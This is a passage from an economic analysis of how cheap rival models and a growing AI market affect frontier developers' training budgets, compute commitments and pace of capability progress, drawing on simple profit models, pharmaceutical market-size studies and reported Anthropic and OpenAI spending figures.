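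The effect should weaken as chipmakers and cloud companies respond to the high rents. Kerravala reports that the largest cloud companies brought Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems into use in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Nvidia also spends some of its profits developing better chips, which frontier developers later use for training. So money that goes to Nvidia today can help a frontier developer in a few years, though it also helps that developer's rivals.

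Amazon CEO Andy Jassy said in July that the company would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026, and that he believed the same would be true in 2027.

### Contracts that outlast demand

Developers sign long contracts to secure chips and avoid high short-term rents, but must then pay even if customers leave. In early November, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in future commitments, almost all for computing and infrastructure. An update on November 10 raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

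Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. It expects the total to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. For computing to stay at 58% of revenue, its share in the third quarter, Anthropic will need revenue to average about $183 billion a year, or 2.7 times its third-quarter pace.

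Anthropic may be able to avoid some of these payments. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) found that $213.8 billion of the original total was conditional or could be cancelled, which leaves more than $680 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates it will spend another $150 billion to $175 billion on computing not included in the original total.

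Anthropic's customers have promised much less. Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, and that the company had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future business in June. Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that agree to spend a minimum amount over several years. These contracts make its revenue safer, but the discounts reduce what it earns per token.

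Other companies in the supply chain have made similar promises. At the end of September, Google had $924 billion in purchase commitments, plus $152 billion in leases that hadn't started and other obligations. Nvidia's agreements with its suppliers run through the end of the decade. Anthropic has agreed to buy about $121 billion of computing from Google, which gives Google a reason to build data centers and order equipment. Adding these commitments together would count some of the same spending more than once.

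Investment can remain high for years after demand weakens. A cloud company with a signed contract has good reason to finish the data center, and a chipmaker with firm orders keeps producing. Spending falls later, when companies don't replace expired contracts. A record year for capital spending may therefore mostly reflect what companies expected when they signed, before they knew how customers would respond to cheaper tokens.

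Weaker demand could even help frontier research for a time. If customers use fewer tokens, a developer with long contracts has spare chips that it has already agreed to pay for, and its researchers can use them at little extra cost. Anthropic's $131 billion in cash would help it keep paying during a short slump. In a longer one, it would have to raise more money from investors after its sales had fallen, or renegotiate with its suppliers.

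## How much do investment and capability respond to a larger market?

A developer that has secured money and chips still has to decide how much of each to use for its next model. A larger market is a reason to use more, because it raises the revenue a better model can bring in without raising the cost of training it.

To see how much more the developer should spend, suppose that its gross profit from the model is

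gross profit = B C^h

C is training spending. B is the size of the prize, which doubles when the number of similar customers doubles. The exponent h lies between 0 and 1 and is the percentage by which gross profit rises when training spending rises by 1%. Each extra dollar of training earns less than the one before, so the developer should stop when the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of gross profit. That happens at

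C = (hB)^(1/(1−h))

The best training budget is therefore proportional to B^(1/(1−h)). The table shows what happens when B doubles.

| h | Best training spending | Model's value to each customer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times |

Spending more than doubles in every row because a better model earns more from each customer, old or new, which makes more training worthwhile. The same effect magnifies losses, so if a cheap rival takes a fifth of the prize, the best training budget falls by 24% at h = 0.2 and by 36% at h = 0.5.

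New customers increase the payoff from a better model only to the extent that they will pay for the improvement. If the number of customers doubles, but the new ones would pay a quarter as much for the improvement as the old ones, B rises by 25%. The best budget then rises by 32% at h = 0.2 or 56% at h = 0.5.

### A theory of the training budget

The rule takes h as given. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) instead derives the best training budget from what buyers want and how models improve with training.

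They assume that each buyer has a minimum quality below which a model is useless to them. A law firm might need a model that almost never invents a court case, while a student might put up with a few mistakes. A better model passes more buyers' thresholds, so the developer can charge more for its tokens:

p = ω f(q) − δt

Here p is the price, t is the number of tokens sold, q is the model's quality, and ω and δ are constants that set the scale of demand. The function f(q) measures how many thresholds the model passes, and γ controls its shape. At γ = −1, each equal step in quality adds the same number of buyers, while at γ = 0, each doubling of quality does. Hao and Merrill consider 0 a reasonable default, though they are quite unsure about it.

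Quality depends on the number of parameters, n, and the number of training tokens, d:

q = min(a n^α, b d^α), with α about 0.3

The smaller of the two terms determines the quality, so the developer has to increase parameters and data together. The constants a and b measure how efficiently the training method uses each.

Training and serving the model costs (6nd + 2nt)/E dollars, where E is the number of calculations a dollar buys. The first term is the cost of training, and the second is the cost of serving, which is higher per token for a larger model. The developer chooses n, d and t to maximize profit.

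The result depends on whether the developer has enough data. If it does, better chips raise the best training budget, because they make it profitable to train and serve a much larger model. When a dollar buys twice as many calculations, the best budget in dollars can grow by a factor of up to 2 at γ = 0 and up to 3.6 at γ = −1.

If the developer has already used all the available data, a larger model is no better, so only one size of training run is worth doing. Better chips then make that run cheaper, and doubling E halves the budget. A larger market doesn't raise training spending in this case, because the extra revenue doesn't give the developer more data to train on. Developers can partly get around this by using models to generate new training data, which also takes computing.

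When data are plentiful, the equations imply that the best training budget responds strongly to market size. Doubling the number of similar buyers halves δ. If serving costs are small compared with the price, this multiplies the best training budget by a little over 2 at γ = 0 and by about 2.7 at γ = −1. The 2.7 figure matches the simple rule at h = 0.3.

Hao and Merrill also ask whether current training spending is justified. They use growth rates from the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that each year the computing used in training grows by a factor of 5, calculations per dollar by 1.37, and the efficiency of training methods by 3. The table gives the fastest yearly growth in training spending that is justified under their model.

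| | Chips keep improving | Chips stop improving |
|---|---|---|
| γ = −1 (demand grows in step with quality) | 7.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| γ = 0 (the default) | 4.1-fold | 3.0-fold |

They conclude that 5-fold growth is too fast at γ = 0 and becomes profitable only at about γ = −0.77, where demand barely diminishes as quality rises. But their limits are in dollars, while the 5-fold growth is in calculations. Since a dollar buys 1.37 times as many calculations each year, training spending has grown only about 3.6-fold a year, which is within the limit at γ = 0.

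That isn't conclusive, because the limits are rough. Hao and Merrill use a separate formula when γ isn't 0, and with the units corrected it still requires a γ of about −0.62. They expect that both formulas could be tightened. Their result for stalled chips is more robust. If chips stopped improving, increasing computing 5-fold each year would require spending to grow 5-fold each year, which is above both limits.

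The model has one developer with a monopoly, so it leaves out rivals who would share the profits. It also leaves out the possibility that better AI models speed up AI research itself, which would make training more valuable than it is in the model.

### How drug companies responded to larger markets

It is hard to measure how research responds to market size, because a good new product also creates its own market. Studies of medicine can avoid this problem because the number of people who need a drug can change for reasons unrelated to research.

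Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, used the aging of the American baby boomers to estimate how market size affects the number of new drugs. They calculated how much people of each age spend on each category of drug, and from that how each category's potential market changed as the population aged. The market shrank for drugs used by the young and grew for drugs used by the middle-aged, and the number of new drugs in each category rose or fell with its market. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, the number of new drugs rose by about 4%, not counting generic copies.

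The number of new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales, so the response is less dramatic than it looks. Acemoglu and Linn found in other data that sales also rose by about 4% when the potential market grew by 1%.

*Market size and pharmaceutical innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) found a much weaker response. The researchers used sales data from 14 countries between 1997 and 2007 to estimate how much revenue new drugs for each group of diseases could expect over their lifetimes. They also counted the drugs with new active ingredients that companies launched in each group. Because new drugs can themselves raise revenue, the researchers used only the part of revenue they could predict from population, national income and deaths from the diseases. A 10% larger market had 2.3% more new drugs, or one more drug for every $2.5 billion in additional revenue.

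Dubois and colleagues also review earlier estimates. Frank Lichtenberg studied the number of people with cancer, Amy Finkelstein American policies that made vaccines more profitable, and Blume-Kohout and Sood the introduction of drug coverage in Medicare, the American health insurance program for the elderly.

| Study | What the study counted | Increase for a 1% larger market |
|---|---|---|
| Dubois and colleagues | Drugs with new active ingredients | 0.23% |
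| Lichtenberg | Chemotherapy treatments | 0.58% |
| Acemoglu and Linn, using actual sales | New drugs other than generics | about 1% |
| Finkelstein | Vaccines on the market | 2.75% |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Early clinical trials | 2.8% |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. A company can quickly start more trials when a market grows, but many of those trials won't lead to a useful drug. Vaccines also have different development and approval costs from other drugs. The low estimate covers only drugs with new active ingredients and uses worldwide revenue, while Acemoglu and Linn's data are American and include new versions of existing drugs.

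Dubois and colleagues offer several reasons why the number of new drugs might grow more slowly than the market. More companies enter a larger market, so they compete harder on price and sometimes duplicate one another's research. They may also use up the easiest ideas.

The estimates for new drugs fit the simple rule fairly well. If the number of new drugs grows like C^h, the rule predicts that a 1% larger market leads to h/(1−h) percent more new drugs. A response of 0.23% implies an h of about 0.19, and a response of 1% implies an h of 0.5.

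The rule is less accurate for research spending, which it predicts will always rise by more than the market. Dubois and colleagues cite a finding by Giaccotto and colleagues that a 1% higher drug price raised research spending by only 0.58%. One likely reason is that the rule assumes a company can buy any amount of research at the same cost, but companies have to compete for a limited number of scientists. AI developers also compete for limited supplies of researchers and chips, so the 2.4-fold to 4-fold increases above are probably too high for a market that doubles within a year or two.

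The response in AI could be weaker or stronger than in medicine. These studies mostly compare one group of diseases with another, so some of the response comes from companies moving research from a shrinking market to a growing one. When demand rises for AI as a whole, companies can't shift research from another part of AI, which suggests a weaker response. But a better general model can be worth more to programmers, lawyers and customer service teams at once, whereas a new heart drug helps only heart patients.

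Frontier AI developers can also respond to a larger market much sooner than drug companies can. They release new models several times a year, while a drug typically takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval. Acemoglu and Linn found that drug companies respond to market changes 10 to 20 years before they happen. But a frontier developer usually has only a few months to recoup a model's costs before rivals catch up, whereas patents protect a new drug for years.

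### What more computing buys

A training run with 10 times as much computing has about three times as many parameters and three times as much data, which raises quality by roughly 41% under Hao and Merrill's equation. Published estimates of the exponent α range from about 0.2 to 0.35, which would put the gain between 26% and 50%. But quality here means the model's accuracy at predicting text, and a modest gain in that accuracy can let it do well at a job it would otherwise fail.

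Converting the extra spending into months of normal progress makes its effect easier to grasp. By the Epoch AI estimates above, developers use 5 times as much computing for training each year and get 3 times as much out of each unit of computing, a combined gain of 15-fold. If doubling the market leads a developer to spend 2.4 to 4 times as much on training, as the simple rule predicts, and chip prices stay the same, the extra spending is equivalent to about four to six months of the combined gain.

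This would be a one-time jump. For progress to stay faster, the market would have to keep growing faster than it otherwise would. The 5-fold yearly growth in training already reflects a rapidly growing market, so only the extra growth that cheap models cause would speed up progress.

Final training runs are also a small part of what developers spend on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data and other research. The fixed cost that a larger market has to cover is therefore much bigger than the cost of the final training runs.

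GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's. But OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so developing GPT-5 probably took more computing in total. A developer with more money can use it to find better training methods instead of making the final run larger.

How much more computing speeds up research depends on what else the researchers need. Suppose the pace of research depends equally on staff and computing, and doubling both would double it. Doubling the computing alone would then raise the pace by only 41%, because the same number of people would have to think up and interpret the additional experiments.

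AI agents may be loosening this limit by doing some of the work. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, was recently doubling about every month. If agents can replace enough human research work, a developer can turn money into progress without first hiring more people. Capability would then respond more strongly to spending than it did a few years ago.

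### How developers divide computing between research and customers

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have used far more of their computing for research than for serving customers. According to reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on computing to serve customers in 2024, while nearly three quarters of its computing spending went to research.

Anthropic divided its computing spending similarly in the first half of 2026. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026), less than a third of it on serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Kahn puts serving at $2.4 billion, which is 27% of the total and leaves at most $6.5 billion for research. Kahn's $9.7 billion for research exceeds the whole computing bill, so it probably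 includes staff and other costs. Anthropic therefore spent up to 2.7 times as much on computing for research as on computing for customers, rather than the four times that Kahn's figures suggest.

These figures can be used to check the simple rule that, at the best budget, training spending equals h times gross profit. Anthropic's gross profit (revenue minus serving costs) was $13.9 billion, so its $6.5 billion of training spending would imply an h of about 0.47. But Anthropic was developing models for future customers, and it had good reason to expect many more of them. If it expected gross profit to triple by the time those models went on sale, h would be about 0.16. Its budget is therefore consistent with almost any h from 0.2 to 0.5.

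Not all research computing goes to making models more capable. Anthropic estimated that, during one week in July, safety work used about 6% of its computing for AI research and development, and research that AI carried out itself used about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). The company's figures would change if developers agreed to slow down together, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

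Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing capability research by moving some of its computing to other uses, such as serving customers. Developers would publish how they divide their computing so that outsiders could check. In their example, capability research falls from 66% of a developer's computing to 20%, while serving customers takes 51%. If the pace of research depended equally on staff and computing, this cut would slow research by about 45%.

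The proposal also shows that the market can grow without research speeding up. A developer that follows it would want as many customers as possible to pay for the chips its researchers no longer use. Cheap models could then make a slowdown easier to afford by expanding the market.

### Limits that money doesn't remove

Additional revenue speeds up research most when a shortage of money is holding it back. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. If so, a cheap model may have little short-run effect on frontier research, whether it raises developers' profits by bringing in more customers or takes some of those profits away.

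The supply of chips is a firmer limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 2.6-fold a year, so a developer growing fourfold needs a larger share of that capacity every year. A developer that started with 10% could keep growing at that rate for about five years before it was using every AI chip in the world, and two such developers would run out of chips sooner.

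If growth in training compute had to slow to match the supply of chips, progress would slow by less, because training methods would continue to improve. At present rates, training compute and better methods together produce a 15-fold gain in 12 months. If training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, the same gain would take about 16 months. If methods also improved more slowly, at 2-fold a year instead of 3-fold, because researchers had less compute for experiments, it would take about 20 months.

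Developers can also decide to wait when they have both money and chips. In late November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and could easily have paid for the training run, but it wanted time to improve its security and its methods for making models behave as intended. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had interpreted the company's stock market filing to mean that it would not slow down on its own.

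The delay stops only the main run, while smaller-scale research continues. If Anthropic divides its research computing roughly as OpenAI did in 2024, most of it will stay in use during those six weeks. But six weeks is a long time in a market where the typical frontier model loses half its share of revenue in 12 weeks, and a developer gives up more by waiting when there are more customers to win.

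## Under what conditions does market expansion outweigh lost revenue?

Cheap models can bring a frontier developer more customers while reducing what it earns from each one. A rough model can combine these two effects with the training rule from the previous section. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the real market.

In that rule, a developer's gross profit from a model is B C^h, where C is training spending and B is the size of the prize. The prize has two parts:

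B = N × m

Cheap models give the developer a reason to spend more on training if the number of paying customers grows by a larger factor than gross profit per customer, at a given quality, shrinks. If gross profit per customer halves, the number of customers has to more than double.

Suppose capability is proportional to C^0.3 and gross profit is proportional to capability, so h is 0.3. The best training budget is then proportional to B^1.43, and capability to B^0.43. The table shows two cases in which gross profit per customer halves.

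| | Customers triple | Customers grow by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the prize (B) | up 50% | down 30% |
| Best training spending | up 78% | down 40% |
| Capability | up 19% | down 14% |

At the 15-fold yearly gain from training described in the previous section, the extra spending in the first case adds the equivalent of about two and a half months of normal progress, while the cut in the second case removes a little over two months.

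N should include only the growth that cheap models cause, which can be much less than total growth. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) estimates that weekly use of closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on OpenRouter grew about 39-fold between January 2025 and July 2026. Over that period, their share of all tokens fell from 64% to 23%. With 39 times as many tokens, gross profit per token could fall by 97% before total gross profit declined. But those developers also released much better models during that time, and would have gained many of the new tokens even without cheap rivals.

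A stronger capability response makes both the gain and the loss larger. The next table repeats the two cases with different values of h.

| h | Capability if customers triple | Capability if customers grow by 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up 5% | down 4% |
| 0.3 | up 19% | down 14% |
| 0.5 | up 50% | down 30% |

The direction is the same in every row because it depends only on whether B rises or falls. So in this model, evidence that frontier capability responds strongly to money can't show whether cheap models speed up or slow down frontier development.

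### When a better model restores the premium

That conclusion depends on a cheap rival taking the same percentage of the developer's gross profit no matter how good the developer's model is. If customers instead pay for the difference in value between the two models, as in the earlier example with a free open model, the developer can win back some of its premium by improving its model.

Suppose 100 customers each get $10 of value a day from a closed model and could get $4 from a free one. They pay $6 each, so the developer earns $600 a day, ignoring serving costs. The free model then improves to $7 and brings in 40 more customers. The table shows what the developer earns if it keeps its old model and if it chooses the best new training budget.

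| | Value of the closed model | Premium per customer | Gross profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the free model improves | $10.00 | $6.00 | $600 |
| After, with the old closed model | $10.00 | $3.00 | $420 |
| After, with a new model, h = 0.1 | $10.38 | $3.38 | $473 |
| After, with a new model, h = 0.3 | $11.55 | $4.55 | $637 |

As in the unfavorable case above, customers grew by 40% and the premium initially halved. But whether gross profit ends up above or below $600 now depends on the strength of the capability response, with the threshold at an h of about 0.26.

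The best training budget rises at both values of h, because the developer can sell each improvement to 140 customers instead of 100. At h = 0.3 it rises by 62%, whereas in the first model the same change in the market cut it by 40%. As in the earlier example, the free model's value doesn't affect the best budget. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), a theoretical study of a model provider and the businesses that use its model, similarly concludes that open-weight models change what those businesses could get elsewhere but not the amount invested in safety.

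At h = 0.3, the developer's training budget rises from $300 to $485 a day, so its profit after training falls from $300 to $152. But if the free model were worth more than about $8.10, the developer would lose money at any training budget and would have no commercial reason to train a new model, unless it expected the market to grow further. A steadily improving rival could therefore leave frontier spending unchanged for a long time and then stop it suddenly.

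Competition between frontier developers can also make a lead especially valuable. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if three equal developers each have 27% of the market, one that moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability, or about three and a half months at the recent pace of the frontier, raises its share to 46%. One that falls the same distance behind drops to 14%. In their simulation of continuous investment, the leader keeps pace with the frontier, while the developer behind invests almost nothing. New demand might therefore increase one developer's training budget and do little for another's.

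A better model can also do work that a cheap rival can't, which adds customers who pay the full premium. In the unfavorable case, this work would have to bring in 30% of the original prize to make up for the loss. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that the best closed models will power the strongest coding agents and knowledge work, and that the best open models won't be good enough for many uses.

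The developer may have such a market to itself for only a few months. According to RedMonk (2026), new models from Anthropic and OpenAI became far more useful in November 2025. RedMonk thinks open-weight models reached the original Opus level in either April or August 2026, depending on the definition, a lead of five to nine months. Closed models had improved further by then, but customers who needed only the November level had a cheaper choice.

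### Conditions that change the result

The table lists six conditions that affect the prize or how much of it is spent on training. Each row applies when the other conditions stay the same.

| Condition | More frontier training if | Less frontier training if |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of the price cut | Serving models becomes cheaper | Rivals force prices down, or customers leave for open-weight models |
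| Speed of imitation | Rivals are close enough to threaten the leader but need months to catch up | Rivals match each new model almost at once |
| New customers' willingness to pay for quality | They will pay extra for a better model | A cheap model already meets their needs |
| Chip supply | Supply grows with demand | Supply is fixed, so demand raises chip prices |
| Outside funding in place of retained profit | Investors expect the market to grow | Investors expect margins to keep falling |
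| State or strategic motives | Backers want the best model even if it earns little | Backers keep cheap rivals in business even if they lose money |

In the earlier example of a price cut from $10 to $7 per million tokens, gross profit fell by 23% if a rival forced the cut and rose by 7% if serving became cheaper. If B changes by the same percentages, the best training budget falls by 32% in the first case and rises by 11% in the second.

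Investors seem to have distinguished between these causes when two Chinese models appeared. Taboga reports that the S&P 500 fell 1.5% around each release, but different companies lost the most. Nvidia fell 17.0% after DeepSeek R1 and only 4.6% after Kimi K3. After K3, the larger losses were among other Chinese developers, with Zhipu AI (Z.ai) falling 35.1% and MiniMax 17.1%. Taboga interprets R1 as news that AI might need less computing, and K3 as news that another supplier had arrived at existing frontier prices. Running a standard set of tests with K3 cost only 29% less than with GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is only suggestive because other news affected both periods, including company earnings and, in July 2026, renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

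A new supplier does the most damage to companies that sell little besides a model. Alibaba and Tencent also develop open-weight models, but their shares fell only about 1% after K3. Taboga points out that they can earn money from cloud services, distribution and existing customers when models become cheap. American developers have some of the same protection if customers pay for a coding agent, security guarantees and support as well as the model.

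### How fast rivals can copy the leader

Imitation can speed up or slow down growth. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) models industries in which two companies compete to improve their technology. In the model, a little imitation almost always speeds up growth because more companies end up with close rivals, which gives them a strong reason to innovate. But as copying becomes effortless, growth falls to zero, because no company keeps a lead long enough to recover what it spent to gain it. Even a little imitation can slow growth if the two companies' products are already nearly perfect substitutes.

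How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the kind of work. The gap is about four months on average, but 6–7 months in cybersecurity, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If a model earned money only until open models matched it, a model with a lead of six and a half months would earn 63% more than one with a lead of four months, and the best training budget would be twice as large.

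Long tasks may also be harder to copy, because a follower that relies on distillation sees few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Taboga gives the chance that the copy departs from the original's path at least once in T steps as

1 − (1 − ε)^T

where ε is the chance of departing at each step. If ε is 1%, the copy goes off course in 10% of 10-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks. Followers can reduce this problem by training their models on the tasks themselves, and Taboga considers it an open question how much protection the leaders have.

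### What new customers will pay for

Many new customers may have no use for a better model. Mozilla's chief technology officer told Axios that frontier AI is more than everyday work needs, and that cheaper models can cost as little as one-fiftieth as much for routine tasks.

In the favorable case, customers tripled and the prize grew by half. If the new customers would pay only a quarter as much for quality as the original ones, the prize would shrink by 25% and the best training budget by 34%. The prize shrinks unless the new customers would pay at least half as much for quality as the original ones.

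Usage data from OpenRouter suggests that customers' willingness to switch to newer models differs greatly between kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues found that a frontier model's share of programming use halves in about nine weeks, while its share of role-play takes seven months to halve. Its share of translation doesn't decline at all. The average token in translation comes from a model that has been on sale for 25 weeks, compared with 9 weeks in programming. A developer can keep earning money from translation customers with the same model for a long time, but those customers give it little reason to train the next one.

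### When the supply of chips is fixed

Higher chip prices directly offset a larger prize. If the cost of each unit of training computing is multiplied by r, capability is proportional to (B/r)^0.43, where B is the size of the prize. In the favorable case, a 28% rise in chip prices would reduce the gain in capability from 19% to 7%, even if serving costs stayed the same. The developer would spend 61% more on training but get only 25% more computing. If chip prices rose by 50%, capability wouldn't improve.

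This could happen if every developer sees the same larger market and bids for a fixed supply of chips. Aghion and colleagues describe a similar effect with workers. Stronger competition increases demand for production and research staff, which raises wages and so reduces the reward for innovating.

### Investors, governments and other backers

Outside funding matters most when prices fall before new customers arrive. Suppose a developer earns $1,000 in gross profit and spends $300 of it on training. In the favorable case, its best training budget rises to $535. But if the price cut comes first, gross profit drops to $500 until the new customers arrive, so a developer without investors couldn't afford the larger budget even if it spent all its gross profit on training. A developer with patient investors could start training for the larger market immediately.

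OpenAI and Anthropic relied heavily on funding from investors in 2025. Zhang and colleagues' estimates imply that OpenAI had about $3.5 billion of revenue left after paying for inference, and spent $8.3 billion on computing for research. Anthropic had about $1.5 billion left and spent $4.1 billion. Their training budgets therefore depended more on what investors expected than on what customers were paying. Relying on investors makes a developer less vulnerable to a temporary fall in profit. But if investors decide that cheap rivals will keep margins low, the developer may have to cut training while its sales are still growing.

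Some backers want a leading model for reasons that have little to do with AI customers, such as national security or sales of another product. Suppose these reasons make up half the total reward for a better model. A 30% fall in the commercial part then reduces the total by only 15%, and the best training budget falls by 21% instead of 40%. Market expansion also has a smaller effect, raising the budget by 38% instead of 78% in the favorable case.

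Governments may want open models for similar reasons, and their support can keep cheap rivals in the market. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalizing open models would cede leadership in them to other countries. Nagle, who estimated how much customers could save by using open models, told MIT Sloan that countries with little money will turn to them, and that American market influence may wane if all the open models come from China. A government persuaded by these arguments might support open models even if they reduce the profits of its own frontier developers. Rivals with such support can keep prices low for years without earning enough to pay for their own training.
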